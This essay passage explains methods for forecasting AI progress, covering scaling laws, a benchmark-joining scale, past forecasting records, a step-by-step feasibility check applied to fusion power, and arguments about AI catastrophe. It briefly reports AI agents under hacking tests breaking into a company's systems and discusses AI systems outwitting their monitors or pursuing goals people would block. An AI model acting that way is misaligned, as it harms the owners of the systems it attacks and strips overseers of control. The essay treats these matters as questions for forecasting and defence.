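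C₀ is a constant that depends on the kind of model and text. To use such a law, researchers train several small models with different amounts of computation and plot the loss against the computation on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger amounts of computation. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%. If a small model has a loss of 2.5, one trained with a thousand times more computation should have a loss of about 1.77. It would typically give the correct next word a probability of about 17%, compared with about 8% for the small model.

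These predictions can be accurate across large increases in computation. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

Few people care about a model's loss itself, and it is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes scaling laws for tasks as much noisier and less reliable than those for loss, partly because further training after the main run can bring out very different abilities in models of similar size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of these task laws extrapolate reliably. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), models improve steadily at some tasks as they grow, level off at others and get worse at a few. The paper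 proposes training a neural network on the past results of many models to predict how the next ones will score. Across 66 tasks, all of which people already knew how to mark, the network's predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

### Joining benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a standard set of test questions. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years or even months, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second test is. Researchers can then compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test.

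The formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer starts with guesses for all these numbers and adjusts them until the formula matches the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they fixed one older benchmark at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

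GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had one of 2.65. Suppose a new benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. The formula gives a predicted score of about 6% for GPT-4 and 33% for GPT-5. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 a year, so a leading model one year after GPT-5 should score about 60%. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4. By their conversion, such a model could complete software tasks that take people around 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

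In a test on past data, a forecast made with this method in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when companies released models that reason at length before they answer. The pace of improvement seems to have nearly doubled in 2024.

The choice of growth curve matters more for longer forecasts. Suppose an AI's capability doubles in the first year. If every later doubling also takes a year, there will be nine doublings in nine years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, there will be about 22, and the formula reaches infinity in year ten. After two years the curves differ by only about a tenth of a doubling, so early data could hardly distinguish them. Ord shows that economists' usual equation for AI that improves AI leaves out some kinds of growth between these two, so choosing that equation already determines much of the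 forecast.

### Why the curves do not reach ageing

Neither method can predict when an AI will reverse ageing. If every model so far scores zero on a task, the formula fits almost equally well whether the difficulty is 10 or 50. Ho and colleagues notice a milder form of this problem with the newest benchmarks. They think they overestimate the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models do well on them yet.

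Their scale also reduces ability to one number, although models have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images. The benchmarks emphasise mathematics and reasoning, and none of them requires a model to run a laboratory, raise money or wait for mice to age during an experiment. A model's score could keep rising while the biological facts it needed to tackle ageing remained unknown.

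AI systems become difficult to test beyond human level because people can no longer supply the answers. Genewein and colleagues suggest contests between AI systems, already used to rate superhuman chess programs, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress. They warn that results on open-ended goals come slowly. A treatment for ageing, for example, would be tested in a medical trial.

### How forecasts have fared

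In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and "superforecasters" with excellent records made forecasts about future risks and technologies. The table shows some of the results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
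| AI scores as high on MATH as it later did | 9.3% chance | 21.4% chance | It did |
| Price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air in 2024 | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

Both groups expected too little from AI on tests and too much from climate machinery. Companies have also expected too much from AI. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla cars would be able to work as driverless taxis the next year. Tesla began a small taxi service in June 2025, with a human monitor in each car.

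Experts were still underestimating AI's test results at the end of 2025. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% when the institute published the results. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two, a smaller advance than the percentages suggest.

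Events may also have overtaken a forecast in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these problems carries a million-dollar prize, and one concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force if it is smooth enough. If the proof is correct and meets this condition, AI has solved the problem, or substantially helped to solve it, 14 years before the forecast's date.

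Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. In a survey about 2025, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public concern about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The blog Planned Obsolescence predicted somewhat higher benchmark scores and far lower revenue than AI companies achieved. Most survey respondents came through one newsletter and its social media posts, and they tended to expect advanced AI soon, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. They may therefore have been better prepared for fast progress than the experts of 2022.

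Past forecasts give some support to the evidence-first approach. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend, though partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. A newer forecast will provide another test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. In 2026 this was about 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030. If it doubled every five months, the pace Ho and colleagues estimate for a similar measure, it would reach eight hours in about a year.

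AI systems may soon make these forecasts themselves. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The contest's questions concerned events over the following months, whereas a forecast of what a superintelligence would achieve against ageing if it had a thousand laboratories depends on a condition that may never be met. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when researchers tested AI in about 2025, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Nobody has yet shown that newer systems match the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

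### Judging one capability at a time

A forecaster who wants to know about a particular capability can work through six steps:

1. Specify the result and how good it has to be.
2. Look for a law or theorem that forbids it by every route.
3. Look for a natural system that already does it, and note how its conditions differ.
4. List the information and the steps that the task requires.
5. Estimate the time and cost of each step, and which steps have to wait for others.
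6. Name an observation that would raise or lower the estimate.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a forecasting AI how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. The AI read websites for five minutes and answered 7%. It noted that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that a new project to prevent them was at least five to seven years from selling anything, and that many people would not bother to use a nasal spray every day. It also found that nobody routinely counts colds nationwide, so even a real success might be hard to confirm.

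A long list of requirements produces a low estimate because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. This is fair if every step is necessary, but the estimate is too low if another route avoids one of them. The 7% estimate was also based on the assumption that AI would not cause a dramatic acceleration, so it doesn't apply to a superintelligence.

Commercial fusion power is an example of how to apply the steps to a superintelligence. Suppose the task is to build a fusion plant that supplies a gigawatt of electricity for a year at a price customers will pay without subsidies. In 2022, scientists in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet after their lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to it. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was far from a power station.

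No known law of physics forbids a fusion power plant. Fusion releases energy steadily in the Sun, though under conditions engineers can't copy. The reaction they have studied most combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. They know roughly how hot and dense the fuel must be and how long it must stay hot, and a superintelligence could probably improve the design a great deal through simulation.

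Other parts of the problem need experiments. A one-gigawatt plant would burn more than 100 kilograms of tritium a year, but the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. The plant would therefore have to make its own tritium from lithium, and nobody has yet run a complete system that makes as much as it burns. Nobody knows how long the reactor's walls would survive the reaction's neutrons, either.

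Suppose a superintelligence needed three years to build a prototype fusion plant, three to see how its walls wore out and three to build the final plant. The project would take nine years and many billions of dollars, even if the thinking took no time. Testing wall materials elsewhere during construction could save a few years. The price of its power is harder to forecast because it depends on competitors, and the superintelligence might also make solar panels and batteries so cheap that nobody wanted fusion power.

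On this evidence, a superintelligence with plenty of money would probably have a working plant within twenty years, but it is unclear whether the plant would pay for itself. Both outcomes would look more likely if a reactor made more tritium than it burned for a whole year, and less likely if walls of several different materials failed within months.

### Catastrophes that depend on a single capability

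Some accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe depend on one disputed capability. In Yudkowsky's protein scenario, the AI has to design many new parts that work together almost on the first try. An analyst can examine each step of such a scenario in the same way as fusion. If a necessary step is infeasible, the scenario fails. Otherwise, defenders can use the analysis to see where to act. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, however likely the rest of the plan is to work.

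Other arguments depend only on an AI having a general advantage over people. If an AI is better than people at planning, persuasion, programming and making money, and has a goal that they would try to block, it may well succeed, even if nobody can say how. Similarly, we can be confident that a strong chess program will beat a grandmaster even though we can't predict its moves. Aaronson pointed out that such an AI would need only better heuristics than ours.

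Ord gives several reasons why faster AI progress would add to this kind of risk, none of which depends on any particular invention. Safety research might fall behind, or a lead of only a few months could put one developer's AI far ahead of its rivals'. If each new model were a much bigger improvement on the last, people would also have less chance to learn from the harm done by weaker ones.

Critics object that such arguments can't be tested. The physicist who wrote about band gaps imagined someone claiming that a newly started AI could kill everyone on Earth within a minute with a burst of gamma rays. When shown that the plan is absurd, this person replies that the AI is much cleverer than we are and would think of something else. No evidence could count against a claim defended this way.

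This is a good objection to anyone who treats a general advantage as a guarantee of success, but people can test whether the advantage exists. We trust the forecast about chess because programs have won thousands of games. Researchers can likewise measure how often AI systems break into defended networks, change people's minds or outwit the staff who monitor them. If defenders with modest resources kept winning as AI improved, the case for a general advantage would be much weaker.

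In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They exploited ordinary weaknesses in software and needed no new physics or biology. Genewein and colleagues expect more incidents of this kind, because groups of agents under strong pressure to reach a goal find methods that the test's designers did not anticipate.

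One break-in falls far short of defeating governments that control armies and power stations, and nobody knows how large a handicap in resources a superintelligence could overcome. Nobody can safely test this in a full contest, so part of the argument will remain a judgement. Asking whoever has forecast best so far won't settle it either, because in the 2022 tournament the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

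### "Not proven possible" and "not forbidden"

Dismissing a dangerous capability because nobody has proved it possible would be a mistake, since people rarely have such a proof until someone succeeds. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later.

Refuting one plan may also barely change the overall risk. Suppose there were ten independent ways for an AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one would work is 65%, and ruling out one of them lowers it only to 61%. But real plans often share steps, such as getting access to a laboratory, so a single discovery can weaken many of them at once.

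It is equally wrong to treat a scenario as likely because no law forbids it. Physics allows a burglar to open a safe with the first six-digit code he tries, but the chance is one in a million. Physics also allows the guards to catch him. Someone who finds that no law forbids a catastrophe has one less reason to ignore it, but still has to estimate how likely each step is.

Where the estimates remain very uncertain, analysts should favour precautions that don't depend on guessing which plan an AI would use. For example, requiring a person's approval before an AI can move money or send instructions to a laboratory would make many plans harder, including ones nobody has thought of.
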